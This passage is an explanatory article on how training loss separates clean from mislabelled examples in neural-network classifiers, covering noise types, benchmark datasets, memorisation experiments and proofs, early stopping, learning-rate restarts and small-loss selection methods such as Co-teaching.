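# How training loss separates clean from mislabelled examples, and what learning-rate restarts add

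## Wrong labels, training loss and the learning rate

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in the data used to train a classifier. A neural network trained on such data for long enough can fit the wrong labels as closely as the right ones. It usually fits the right ones first, however, so for part of training its loss on an example (a number that measures how badly its output matches the label) gives a clue to whether the label is correct. Since about 2018, researchers have used this clue to search datasets for labelling mistakes. Some also raise the learning rate partway through training, which increases how far each training step moves the network. This is meant to undo the network's fit to wrong labels, so that the loss on those examples rises again.

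### Where wrong labels come from

Supervised classification trains a network on examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label from a fixed list of classes. Training adjusts the network until its outputs agree with the labels, with the aim of also classifying new photographs correctly. The procedure does not check the labels, so if a picture of a dog is labelled "cat", training pushes the network towards "cat" for that picture, just as it would push towards "dog" if the label were correct.

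A training example is clean if its given label is correct and mislabelled if that label is wrong. Researchers often call mislabelled examples "noisy examples". The noise rate is the share of training examples that are mislabelled.

Careful labelling is slow and expensive, so people who need millions of labels turn to cheaper sources. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) mentions Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and the text surrounding images on the web. Labels can also be wrong because the examples are hard even for experts, or because an attacker flipped the labels on purpose. The survey reports noise rates of 8.0% to 38.5% in real datasets. Language models are a more recent source of labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) presents a benchmark for detectors of unsupported statements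 in a language model's answers. One of its sets of noisy labels comes from a commercial language model, which labelled each answer as consistent or inconsistent with the text given to the answering model. This is now a common way to get training labels for such detectors, and the labels include the labelling model's errors.

### Symmetric, pair and instance-dependent noise

In many experiments, researchers start with a well-labelled dataset and deliberately corrupt some of the labels, so they know exactly which ones are wrong. The rule they use to corrupt the labels matters a lot. For example, a dataset might have three classes, dog, cat and fish, and a noise rate of 20%.

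Under symmetric noise, a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other classes. With c classes and a noise rate r, an example keeps its correct label with probability 1 − r and receives each of the others with probability r/(c − 1). For example, if the classes are "dog", "cat" and "fish" and the noise rate is 20%, a dog picture stays "dog" 80% of the time and becomes "cat" or "fish" 10% of the time each.

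Pair noise mislabels some examples of each class, always as the same other class. For example, it might label a fifth of the dogs "cat", a fifth of the cats "fish" and a fifth of the fish "dog", but it would never label a dog "fish".

With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the individual picture. A sharp photograph of a large dog almost always gets the right label, while a blurred one of a small, curled-up dog is often labelled "cat". In the table, which uses invented numbers, a third of the dog pictures are blurred, and the noise rate among dogs is again 20%.

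| Picture of a dog | Label "dog" | Label "cat" | Label "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Pair noise | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Instance-dependent noise, sharp picture | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Instance-dependent noise, blurred picture | 44% | 55% | 1% |

Problems with the same noise rate can therefore differ greatly in difficulty. Under symmetric noise, the correct label remains the most common one in its class until the noise rate reaches (c − 1)/c, which is 90% for ten classes. Under pair noise, the limit is 50% for any number of classes. Under instance-dependent noise, most pictures in a group can have the wrong label, as most of the blurred dogs do, even when the overall noise rate is modest. Those pictures also share a visible feature, so a network could learn "blurred dog means cat" as a general pattern. Symmetric noise has no such pattern, so a network can only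 memorise the wrong labels. Memorising here means fitting the given label of a particular example without having learned a pattern that would predict it.

### The datasets

Four image datasets recur in this research, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes CIFAR-10 as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, so it has only 500 training images per class. Experimenters usually add symmetric or pair noise to these two datasets and treat the original labels as correct, although some of them are wrong.

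CIFAR-10N replaces artificial label errors with human ones. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, paid Mechanical Turk workers to relabel the CIFAR-10 training images, three workers to an image, and published several sets of labels from the answers. The "aggregate" set uses the majority vote and has a noise rate of 9.03%. Taking one worker's answer per image gives about 18%. The "worst" set uses a wrong answer wherever at least one of the three workers gave one, which raises the rate to 40.21%. People made every mistake in the worst set, but no ordinary labelling process would have collected so many.

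In *Learning from Massive Noisy Labeled Data for Image Classification*, Xiao, Xia and colleagues (2015) built Clothing1M from a million photographs of clothes in online shops. They sorted the images into 14 classes using keywords in the sellers' text. They corrected a further 72,409 labels by hand, and the keyword labels matched the corrected ones 61.54% of the time. Nobody has checked most of the million labels, so researchers can score a detector of wrong labels only on the images that have been checked.

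The mistakes in both real-world datasets seem to be instance-dependent. Xiao and colleagues found hoodies labelled "windbreaker" and "jacket", and noticed that the mislabelled ones resembled each other. In CIFAR-10N, the workers confused trucks with automobiles much more often than they confused most other classes, and Wei and colleagues concluded that the chance of a mistake also depends on the image itself. Symmetric noise is therefore an easier test of a method than real mistakes are.

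### Loss

For each input, a classification network computes one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are positive and add up to 1. For a photograph of a dog, they might be 0.90 for "dog", 0.09 for "cat" and 0.01 for "fish".

Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the assigned label:

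loss = −log p(assigned label)

A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105, 0.5 gives 0.693, and 0.01 gives 4.605. The loss falls to zero as the probability approaches 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. If the dog photograph is labelled correctly, its loss is 0.105. If somebody has labelled it "fish", the same network output gives a loss of 4.605, about 44 times as much.

Cross-entropy uses only the assigned label, because whoever runs the training doesn't know the true one. A high loss therefore means that the network gives the assigned label a low probability. The label may be wrong, or it may be correct but attached to an unusual picture that the network has not yet learned to recognise. A low loss doesn't guarantee that the label is correct. Once the network has memorised "fish" for this dog and gives that label a probability of 0.9, the loss on the wrong label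 is also 0.105. Finding wrong labels from the loss therefore depends largely on measuring it at the right time.

### Training and the learning rate

Training lowers the average loss in many small steps. At each step the program draws a mini-batch, a small random group of training examples, and computes the gradient of their average loss. The gradient gives, for every adjustable number in the network (its weights), how quickly the loss would rise if that weight rose. The program then moves all the weights the opposite way:

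new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

In a gradient descent step, if a weight is 0.50 and its gradient is 2, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the weight to 0.30 and a learning rate of 0.01 moves it to 0.48. Gradient descent with mini-batches is called stochastic gradient descent.

An epoch is one full pass through the training set. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* illustrates this with 1,000 examples in mini-batches of 50, which makes 20 steps per epoch. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so with mini-batches of 128 an epoch takes 391 steps, and a run of 200 epochs takes about 78,000. By the end of that run, each image has been used in 200 weight updates, whether its label is right or wrong.

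Training diverges if the learning rate is too large, and takes too long or stops at a poor solution if it is too small, according to *Learning Rate Scheduling*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*. If the rate stays fairly large to the end, the weights can bounce around a good solution without settling into it. Most practitioners therefore use a learning-rate schedule, a rule that changes the rate during training, typically from high to low. Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, describe a common schedule for CIFAR-10 that starts at 0.1 and multiplies the rate by 0.2 after 60, 120 and 160 epochs, ending at 0.0008. Other schedules lower the rate smoothly, and some begin with a warm-up, a short period in which the rate rises from a very small value to the intended maximum.

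A network underfits when it has not yet learned even the general patterns in its training data. At the very start of training with ten classes, it gives each class roughly equal probability, so every example has a loss near 2.3 and the loss can't be used to find wrong labels. A network overfits when it matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. The usual sign is high accuracy on the training set and lower accuracy on a test set. With label noise, overfitting includes memorising the wrong labels. Once a network has memorised them all, every example has a low loss, so the loss again can't be used to find them.

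### Flagging the suspects

The detection task is to find the mislabelled examples in a noisy dataset. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025), a detector gives each example a noise score, which is higher when the label is more likely to be wrong, and flags every example that scores above some threshold. Equivalently, one can sort the examples by score and flag a chosen share from the top. The simplest noise score is the example's loss at some point in training. One can then delete the flagged examples, keep the images without their labels, or pay somebody to relabel them.

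Precision and the false negative rate measure how well a detector flags mislabelled examples. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled, and the false negative rate is the share of mislabelled examples that the detector misses. If 200 of 1,000 examples are mislabelled and a detector flags 200 examples, 170 of them correctly, its precision is 170/200, or 85%. It misses the other 30 mislabelled examples, so its false negative rate is 30/200, or 15%. If an expert then corrects the 170 wrong labels it flagged, 30 remain and the noise rate falls from 20% to 3%.

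The two figures add up to 100% here only because the detector flagged exactly as many examples as there were mistakes. A detector that flags only 100 examples, all correctly, has a precision of 100% but still misses half of the wrong labels. To make results comparable, Pickler and colleagues have every detector flag a share of examples equal to the noise rate, then compare false negative rates. Outside a benchmark, the noise rate is unknown, so someone has to estimate it, for instance by checking a random sample by hand.

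Flagging examples at random gives, on average, a precision equal to the noise rate. In the example, 200 random picks would include about 40 mislabelled examples, for a precision of 20% and a false negative rate of 80%. This is the baseline for judging any reported precision. A precision of 50% is ten times the baseline when 5% of the labels are wrong, but only 1.25 times the baseline when 40% are.

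### Restarts and repeated initialisations

"Restart" can mean two different things in this field, and they have different effects on what the network has memorised.

A learning-rate restart is an abrupt return of the learning rate to a high value after it has come down. The weights stay as they are. Loshchilov and Hutter, who call this a warm restart and proposed it as a way to reach good accuracy in fewer epochs, are explicit that such restarts "are not performed from scratch". In one of their schedules the rate starts at 0.05, sinks along half a cosine wave to zero over 50 epochs, and then jumps back to 0.05. After t epochs of such a descent the rate is

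0.05 × ½ × (1 + cos(π × t/50))

which gives 0.025 at the halfway point. A cycle is the stretch of training from one restart to the next. They add that the jump often makes the network temporarily worse, since large steps carry the weights away from the solution on which they had settled. A warm-up at the beginning of training also raises the learning rate, but it is no restart, because there is no earlier solution to disturb.

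Repeating the initialisation means discarding the network and training a new one from new random weights, so nothing the first network learned or memorised carries over. The new run uses a different seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, so the examples usually arrive in a different order too.

Four cycles of 50 epochs and four separate runs of 50 epochs both take 200 epochs. Networks trained from different seeds share only the data and the design, but each cycle after the first also starts from the weights of the one before. By the start of its fourth cycle, the restarted network has already gone through the data 150 times, and some of what it memorised may still be in its weights. If it has firmly memorised a wrong label in one cycle, it may well give that label a low loss in the next cycle too.

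## Clean examples are fitted first: the experiments of 2016–2017 and the proofs since

### Networks can fit random labels

A network with more weights than training examples has enough capacity to memorise them all, but before 2016 it was unclear whether ordinary training would make it do so. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced all 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained several standard networks on the result. The networks could fit these labels only by memorising them, because the labels were unrelated to the pictures. Zhang and colleagues expected training to stall or slow down a lot.

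| Network | Weights | Random labels: training accuracy | Random labels: test accuracy | True labels: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.6 million | 100.0% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.4 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 100.0% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.2 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

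All four networks fitted nearly every random label, but on test images they did no better than guessing (10% accuracy with ten classes). With the same learning-rate schedule, training took longer than with the true labels by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network needs only 2n + d weights to reproduce any labelling of n examples with d numbers each. Their CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, each cropped to 2,352 numbers, so about 102,000 weights would be enough. The smallest network in the table has about twelve times as many.

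Regularisers, the usual measures against overfitting, did not reliably stop networks from fitting random labels. Weight decay, for example, keeps pulling the weights towards zero, and dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step. With both in use, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.2% of the random labels. On CIFAR-10, weight decay did stop the small AlexNet from fitting random labels, but it did not stop the other designs.

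In further runs, each CIFAR-10 label was randomised with a set probability between 0 and 1. The networks again fitted every training label, but more slowly when more labels were random. Their test error rose gradually towards 90% as more labels were randomised, so they must have learned the remaining pattern and memorised the rest. These runs don't show whether the networks learned the pattern before they memorised the random labels.

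### Patterns first, then noise

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues studied the order in which networks fit examples. They first asked whether networks memorise real data the way they memorise random data. They trained a small fully connected network for one epoch from each of 100 random initialisations and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples.

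If a network memorised each example separately, no example would be easier than another, and the counts would differ only by chance. If the network had a 50% chance of getting each example right in each run, for instance, nearly every example would be right in 35 to 65 of the 100 runs. When the researchers replaced the images with random noise, the counts varied about as much as chance alone predicts. With real data, many examples were right in almost every run and many others were wrong in almost every run. The easy ones presumably fit simple patterns that the network learns within the first epoch, whatever its starting weights. With real images and random labels, the counts varied less than with real data but more than chance would explain, so the network was still finding some shared patterns.

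Next, Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits in ten classes. They tracked accuracy on the training set and on a validation set, which is kept out of training to monitor progress. Validation accuracy peaked while training accuracy was still well short of its final value, then fell as the network fitted the random labels. At that peak, the network had learned the general patterns but had not yet memorised most of the noise.

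They also estimated how complicated the network's decisions were. For each validation image, they searched for a change too small to see, at most 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255, that would alter the predicted class. The share of images for which they found such a change rose sharply as the network moved from fitting the patterns to fitting the noise. This makes sense if memorising a wrong label means giving a small region around one image a different class from everything nearby, because each such region adds a boundary.

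Their experiments with regularisers partly disagree with Zhang and colleagues' conclusion. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones, varying the strength of each regulariser, and compared how much of the random data a network fitted with its accuracy on real validation images. Dropout did best, especially when combined with adversarial training, which adds slightly altered images chosen to fool the network. It considerably reduced accuracy on random labels while reducing accuracy on real data only a little. The two sets of results are compatible, because a regulariser can slow memorisation much more than it slows the learning of patterns, even if it doesn't make memorisation impossible. This lengthens the part of training in which the two kinds of example differ.

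### Why random mistakes largely cancel

A network can learn the right pattern even when many of its training labels contradict it. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept a fixed set of clean examples and added up to 100 randomly labelled ones for each. On MNIST, with 100 added per clean example, 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with 10.1 expected by chance. A four-layer convolutional network trained on this mixture classified 91% of the test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, with ten randomly labelled examples per clean one, a 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy.

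Averaging explains most of this. For one example, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each class's logit is the predicted probability of that class minus its label value, which is 1 for the assigned class and 0 for the others. Averaged over ten equally likely random labels, the label value is 0.1 for every class, so random labels push the network towards giving all classes the same probability. The clean labels raise the probability of the true class. In the MNIST mixture, the probabilities that fit best are 10.9% for the true digit and 9.9% for each of the other nine, so a well-fitted network has low confidence but still ranks the true digit first.

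Within a single mini-batch, the gradients from random labels cancel only roughly. A batch of 128 examples from the most diluted MNIST mixture contains on average 1.3 labels that are certain to be correct. The useful part of the summed gradient grows in proportion to the batch size, and the random part only with the square root of the batch size, so larger batches should help. Rolnick and colleagues found that they did, for batches of 32 to 256. When they simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss, accuracy stopped falling as the noise increased.

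Cancelling depends on the wrong labels being spread across classes. In another MNIST experiment, with 20 noisy labels per clean one, the researchers made some wrong labels more common than others. The network stayed accurate until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. Pair noise reaches that point at a noise rate of 50%.

Two features of the design limit the conclusions it supports. First, the researchers added wrong labels without removing clean ones, and the networks needed many clean ones. To reach 90% on MNIST, they needed about 2,000 with ten random labels per clean label, and about 10,000 with fifty. Second, most of the noisy examples repeated the same images with contradictory labels, which no network can fit simultaneously, though a check with fresh images gave practically the same test accuracy. The experiments also measure what a network has learned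 by the end of training, so they provide little evidence about when it fits which label.

### Both phases in one run

Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, recorded this order directly. They trained a 34-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random, and sorted its predictions on the mislabelled examples by whether they matched the true class, the wrong label, or neither.

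Early in training, the network assigned many of the mislabelled examples to their true class. It classified a dog labelled "frog" as a dog, even though every training step on that picture pushed it towards "frog". Later, it predicted the true class of these examples less often and the wrong label more often, until it had memorised the wrong labels.

The loss on a mislabelled example, such as a dog labelled "frog", starts near 2.3, like the loss on every other example. As the network becomes confident that the picture shows a dog, the probability it assigns to "frog" drops well below 0.1 and the loss rises above 2.3. The loss falls again only when the network begins to memorise the label. The loss on most clean examples falls from the start.

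### A two-class model of the order

A model small enough to work out by hand shows the same two phases. Suppose there are two classes, written +1 and −1, and each input is

x = s·v + z

where s is the true class, v is a fixed vector (the signal) and z is random noise, different for every example. The given label y equals s for most examples and −s for a share d of them. The model has one weight for each dimension of the input. It multiplies each input value by its weight and adds the results to get a score, w·x. The probability it gives to the label y is

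p = 1 / (1 + e^(−y(w·x)))

and the loss is −log p, as before. This is logistic regression, which amounts to a neural network without hidden layers. Working out the gradient shows that one training step adds the following to the weights:

learning rate × average over all examples of (1 − p)·y·x

Each example pushes the weights in the direction that makes its own label more probable. The strength of the push is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that label, so an example the model already fits well hardly pushes.

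Start with all weights at zero. Every p is then ½, and all examples push equally hard. Since y·x = (y·s)·v + y·z, a clean example pushes along +v and a mislabelled one along −v, each with its own noise added. Over many examples the noise nearly averages out, and the first step is about

learning rate × ½ × (1 − 2d)·v

If d is 0.2, the clean examples contribute 0.8 and the mislabelled ones −0.2, which leaves 0.6. The step is smaller than with perfect labels but has the same direction.

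If v has length 1, the learning rate is 1 and we ignore the noise for now, the weights after the first step are 0.3·v. Every example then has a score of 0.3 in favour of its true class, whatever its label. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.554 on clean examples and rises to 0.854 on mislabelled ones.

Further steps widen the gap, but clean examples push less as their fit improves, while mislabelled examples push harder as theirs worsens. Along v, the two pushes balance when the model gives the true class a probability of 1 − d, here 0.8. The clean examples, a share of 0.8, then push with strength 0.2, and the mislabelled examples, a share of 0.2, push the other way with strength 0.8, so both products are 0.16.

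| Stage, with d = 0.2 | Loss of a clean example | Loss of a mislabelled example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero weights | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| After one step | 0.554 | 0.854 |
| Forces along the signal balance | 0.223 | 1.609 |
| After memorisation (every given label at 0.99) | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The last row depends on the noise. At the balance point, each mislabelled example still pushes four times as hard as a clean one, and it pushes along its own noise vector z as well as along v. The pushes along v cancel, but those along the many different z's don't. If the inputs have many dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles, so moving the weights along one vector changes that example's score and hardly affects the others. Training can therefore add a separate small correction for each mislabelled example until the model has fitted them all. With few dimensions, the noise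 vectors overlap, so a correction for one example worsens the fit of others.

These corrections begin with the first step, so clean examples aren't guaranteed to be fitted first. With n training examples, an example's own noise moves its score towards its given label by an amount proportional to |z|²/n in the first step. The signal moves the score towards the true class by an amount proportional to (1 − 2d)·|v|². A mislabelled example first drifts towards its true class only if the second amount is larger. This is more likely when many examples share a strong signal and the label-noise rate is well below one half. If the signal is very weak, the model starts memorising at once.

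The calculation is similar with more classes. For c classes and symmetric noise at rate r, the true class's lead over any other class is 1 − r·c/(c − 1) instead of 1 − 2d. With ten classes, this lead is 0.56 at a noise rate of 40% and zero at 90%. Above 90% it is negative, and the early steps should teach the model to avoid the true class. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, replaced every MNIST label with an incorrect one. Test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. The network must have learned something about the true digits to avoid them so consistently.

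### What has been proved

Liu and colleagues proved this for almost the same model. Their inputs come from two round Gaussian clouds centred on v and −v, where v has length 1, and they flip labels at random, independently of the input. They start from small random weights and run gradient descent on the average loss over the whole dataset. The result holds as the number of examples n and the number of dimensions p both grow without limit, provided that the clouds are narrow enough in each dimension and p/n lies between 1 − d and 1, where d is the fraction of labels flipped. With 1,000 examples and a fifth of the labels flipped, that would mean between 800 and 1,000 dimensions.

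Under these conditions, with a probability that approaches 1, each step in an early phase of training has a clear component along the correct direction. The share of mislabelled examples that the model assigns to their true class rises from at most 50.01% at the start to more than 99.99% at the end of this phase. Over the same period, clean examples come to affect the weights less and mislabelled examples more. If training continues indefinitely, the model fits every wrong label. The lower limit on p/n is included for this last result, because with that many dimensions some set of weights almost certainly fits all the given labels.

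The model is linear, so neither phase needs a deep network. Both come from having many dimensions and from a loss whose gradient shrinks on examples the model already fits.

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) give an earlier proof for a network with one hidden layer in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*. They assume that the inputs form K tight clusters, each belonging to one class, and that at most a fixed share of the labels in any cluster is wrong. They write the classes as numbers between −1 and 1 and train with squared error instead of cross-entropy. If the hidden layer is wide enough, the network predicts the true class of every training example, including the mislabelled ones, after at most on the order of K steps.

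Their explanation uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of the network changes when each weight changes. Some combinations of outputs are easy to move together, since a single change of weights shifts a whole cluster. The singular values of the Jacobian measure how easy each combination is. When the network behaves roughly linearly in its weights, the error in a combination with singular value s shrinks at each step by the factor

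1 − learning rate × s²

so a combination with a tenth of the largest singular value takes about 100 times as many steps. Errors that a whole cluster shares lie mostly in the easy combinations, and isolated wrong labels mostly in the hard ones. For a network trained on the airplanes and automobiles of CIFAR-10, 10,000 images in all, Li and colleagues found only 10 to 20 singular values above a tenth of the largest.

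They also proved that memorising moves the weights further from their starting point. To fit two nearby inputs with different labels, the network must turn a small difference in input into a large difference in output, and the closer the inputs are, the further the weights must move. This may also explain why Zhang and colleagues' networks began to fit random labels sooner when the images were random pixels, since random images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object.

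The method works with much more label noise in practice than the guarantee covers. The guarantee allows the share of wrong labels to be at most one eighth of the smallest gap between the numbers assigned to the classes. The limit is 25% for two classes at −1 and 1, but only 2.8% for ten classes evenly spaced over the same range. In its own MNIST experiment, the group corrupted half of the training labels, and a network stopped early still predicted the true class of nearly all the training digits.

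The proof also keeps the weights close to their starting values, where a network hardly changes the features it uses. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted a proof in which the network does learn features. Their paper, *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, studies a two-layer convolutional network with two classes. Each input has one patch containing a signal, whose sign depends on the true class, and another containing random noise. The training labels are flipped with a fixed probability below one half, and training uses gradient descent with a small constant learning rate.

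The weights of such a network split into a part along the signal and a part along each example's noise patch, and the proof tracks how fast each part grows. At the end of the first stage the signal part is larger, so the network predicts the true class of every example, including the mislabelled ones. By the end of the second stage the training loss is close to zero. The noise part has overtaken the signal part for a constant fraction of the mislabelled examples, so the network predicts the wrong label for them.

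The comparison of |z|²/n with |v|² is also a condition in the theory of Han and colleagues, which requires the square of the signal-to-noise ratio, multiplied by the number of examples, to stay of constant size. If the ratio were too small, the noise part would dominate from the start. They tested the theory with 100 artificial examples, 10% of them mislabelled, and with a deeper network on the airplanes and automobiles of CIFAR-10, with 20% mislabelled. In both tests, the share of mislabelled examples for which the network predicted the given label first fell and later rose, reaching 100% on CIFAR-10. Maps of which pixels mattered showed wings and car outlines up to epoch 41, and scattered bits of background from epoch 81 on.

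*Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) makes a similar argument about fine-tuning large models with low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on with few degrees of freedom. The gradients of clean examples share a few directions, while those of randomly mislabelled examples scatter over many. Training therefore strengthens the shared directions first, and the wrong labels dominate the updates only when the clean examples have little loss left.

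### Early stopping

If a network performs best before it memorises the wrong labels, training can be ended at that point. This method, called early stopping, was in use long before anyone had a proof for it. Han and colleagues show that in their model the test error at the end of the first stage is extremely small when the inputs have enough dimensions. If training continues until the loss is close to zero, the test error is at least half the smaller of the two flipping probabilities. The second result relies on an unusual test set, in which noise patches from the training examples reappear in the test images. A network that has memorised "this background means automobile" then makes mistakes whenever that background recurs. The test error after long training could be smaller on ordinary test data.

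The theory can't be used to decide when to stop training, because the length of the first stage depends on quantities that nobody can measure in a real dataset. In practice, people track accuracy on a validation set and keep the weights from when it peaks. Under symmetric noise, this works even if some of the validation labels are wrong. With ten classes and 40% of the validation labels wrong, a network that classifies 90% of the images correctly agrees with about 54% of the given labels, and one that classifies 70% correctly agrees with about 43%. Both figures understate the true accuracy, but the better network still scores higher. This method is less reliable under pair noise or instance-dependent noise, because a network can increase its agreement with the given labels by learning the mistakes.

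The weights at the stopping point are useful for finding wrong labels because the losses of clean and mislabelled examples are far apart there. In the model of Han and colleagues, every clean example has a loss of at most log 2, or 0.693, at the end of the first stage, and every mislabelled example has at least that much. With two classes, log 2 is the loss at a probability of one half, so this threshold flags the examples whose label differs from the network's prediction. Li and colleagues found a less complete separation on real data when they plotted the losses of a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 after early stopping. With 30% of the labels corrupted, the clean and corrupted examples formed two nearly separate groups, but with 50% the groups overlapped. From 2018 on, the difference in loss became the basis for small-loss selection, in which training continues only on the examples with the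 lowest loss.

Stopping training early may also prevent a network from learning some clean examples, whose high losses then make them look mislabelled. In the proofs, the network fits all clean examples by the end of the first stage, but in the 100 short runs by Arpit and colleagues, networks misclassified many real examples in almost every run.

How much early stopping improves test accuracy depends on the network and the data. Zhang and colleagues saw no benefit on CIFAR-10 with its original labels, but on ImageNet without regularisers, accuracy peaked at 63.2% during training and ended at 59.8%. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) studies this question for kernel gradient flow, a simplified form of training in which the network's features stay fixed. It also reports experiments with real networks, including one in which 5,600 pictures of cats and dogs kept their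 correct labels and another 1,400 received random ones, about half of which would be right by chance. After the early phase, the deeper networks deteriorated less than a two-layer convolutional network or a network with frozen features, although some designs still got visibly worse. Training too long may therefore do less harm in deep networks than in the shallow models that theorists can analyse. This doesn't help with detecting wrong labels, however, because a network can keep most of its test accuracy and still have memorised them.

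### Where the proofs stop

The proofs agree on the mechanism, but they make assumptions that matter for real datasets. Liu and colleagues and Han and colleagues flip labels at random, regardless of the input, which Han and colleagues name as a limitation. Their theorems also cover only two classes, where symmetric noise and pair noise are identical, so they can't show how the two differ. The result by Li and colleagues is more general in that it allows any choice of wrong labels, as long as no cluster contains too many of them.

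A group of similar pictures that are mostly mislabelled, like the blurred dogs labelled "cat", violates all of these assumptions, and a network may well learn the wrong labels in the first phase of training.

The three main proofs also assume gradient descent on the full dataset, a constant learning rate and a model with at most one hidden layer. Practical image networks have dozens of layers and train on mini-batches, usually with momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next), altered copies of the images and a learning rate that starts high and then falls. The experiments on CIFAR-10 suggest that clean examples are still fitted first despite these differences. But none of the theorems covers what happens when the learning rate rises again after the network has memorised some labels.

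*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) describes a case in which the order is reversed. Networks learned modular arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 makes 2 on a twelve-hour clock, from examples with some wrong answers. When trained on the full dataset at every step, they fitted the wrong answers before the right ones. This happened in both small and large networks, and the wrong answers led by more when there were fewer of them. The paper's proposed explanation is that each wrong label can receive a larger training signal than each clean one.

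Photographs of dogs look somewhat alike, so even a crude early pattern fits many clean examples. Sums with the same answer in modular arithmetic have no such obvious likeness, and until the network finds the rule, a correct answer looks as arbitrary as a wrong one. This difference probably matters because the early phase in the two-class model depends on a signal that is easy to pick up from the first step. Before relying on early losses for an unfamiliar kind of data, it would be sensible to test for such a signal by flipping a few labels known to be correct and checking that their losses stay high while the others fall.

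## 2018–2020: Detecting wrong labels by their loss, at one moment and over training

Researchers first used the early difference in loss to limit how much a network memorises wrong labels during training. Their method, small-loss selection, trains the network only on low-loss examples. It also detects wrong labels, because the examples it leaves out are the ones most likely to be mislabelled.

### Choosing what to train on

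Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *MentorNet*, trained one network (the student) with the help of a second (the mentor). The mentor gives each training example a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much that example counts in the student's updates. The simplest rule it can follow comes from an older method called self-paced learning:

weight = 1 if loss ≤ λ, otherwise 0

λ is a threshold that the experimenter sets. The mentor can also learn a rule from a small set of examples whose labels are known to be right or wrong. Its inputs are then the example's loss, the gap between that loss and a moving average for recent mini-batches, the label, and the percentage of training completed. The moving average and the percentage are useful because a loss of 1.0 is low in the first epoch but high once most examples are near 0.1.

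Co-teaching has no mentor. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, trained two networks of the same design side by side, starting from different random weights. For each mini-batch, the procedure has three steps:

1. Each network computes its loss on every example in the batch.
2. Each network selects a share R of the batch, taking the examples with the lowest loss.
3. Each network updates its weights using only the examples that the other network selected.

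The keep rate R falls during the first ten epochs and then stays constant. After T epochs it is

R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/10, 1)

where τ is the share of examples to drop in the long run. Han, Yao and colleagues set τ to the noise rate. With a noise rate of 20% and mini-batches of 128, each network starts with all 128 examples, keeps about 115 after five epochs and about 102 from the tenth epoch on. Training on everything does little harm at first, because memorisation comes later, when the losses have moved apart and the networks can drop the examples with the highest ones.

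Co-teaching uses a second network because a single network's mistakes reinforce themselves. Suppose a network gives a low loss to a picture of a dog labelled "cat". It selects the picture and trains on it, which lowers the loss further, so it selects the picture again in the next epoch. In Co-teaching, the other network trains on the picture instead. That network started from different weights and may still give the picture a high loss, in which case it won't select the picture for the first network. This helps only as long as the two networks make different mistakes, because a wrong label that gets a low loss from both passes both filters.

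The original experiments compared Co-teaching with ordinary training and with a MentorNet that used the self-paced rule. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over the last ten of 200 epochs.

| Noise | Ordinary training | MentorNet | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| Pair, 45% | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

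Selecting examples helped most when there was a lot of noise. At 20% symmetric noise, Co-teaching and MentorNet both did worse than a method that estimates how often each class is mislabelled as each other class and corrects the loss accordingly, which reached 84.6% accuracy. Co-teaching's lead over MentorNet was largest under pair noise.

### From a loss to a probability

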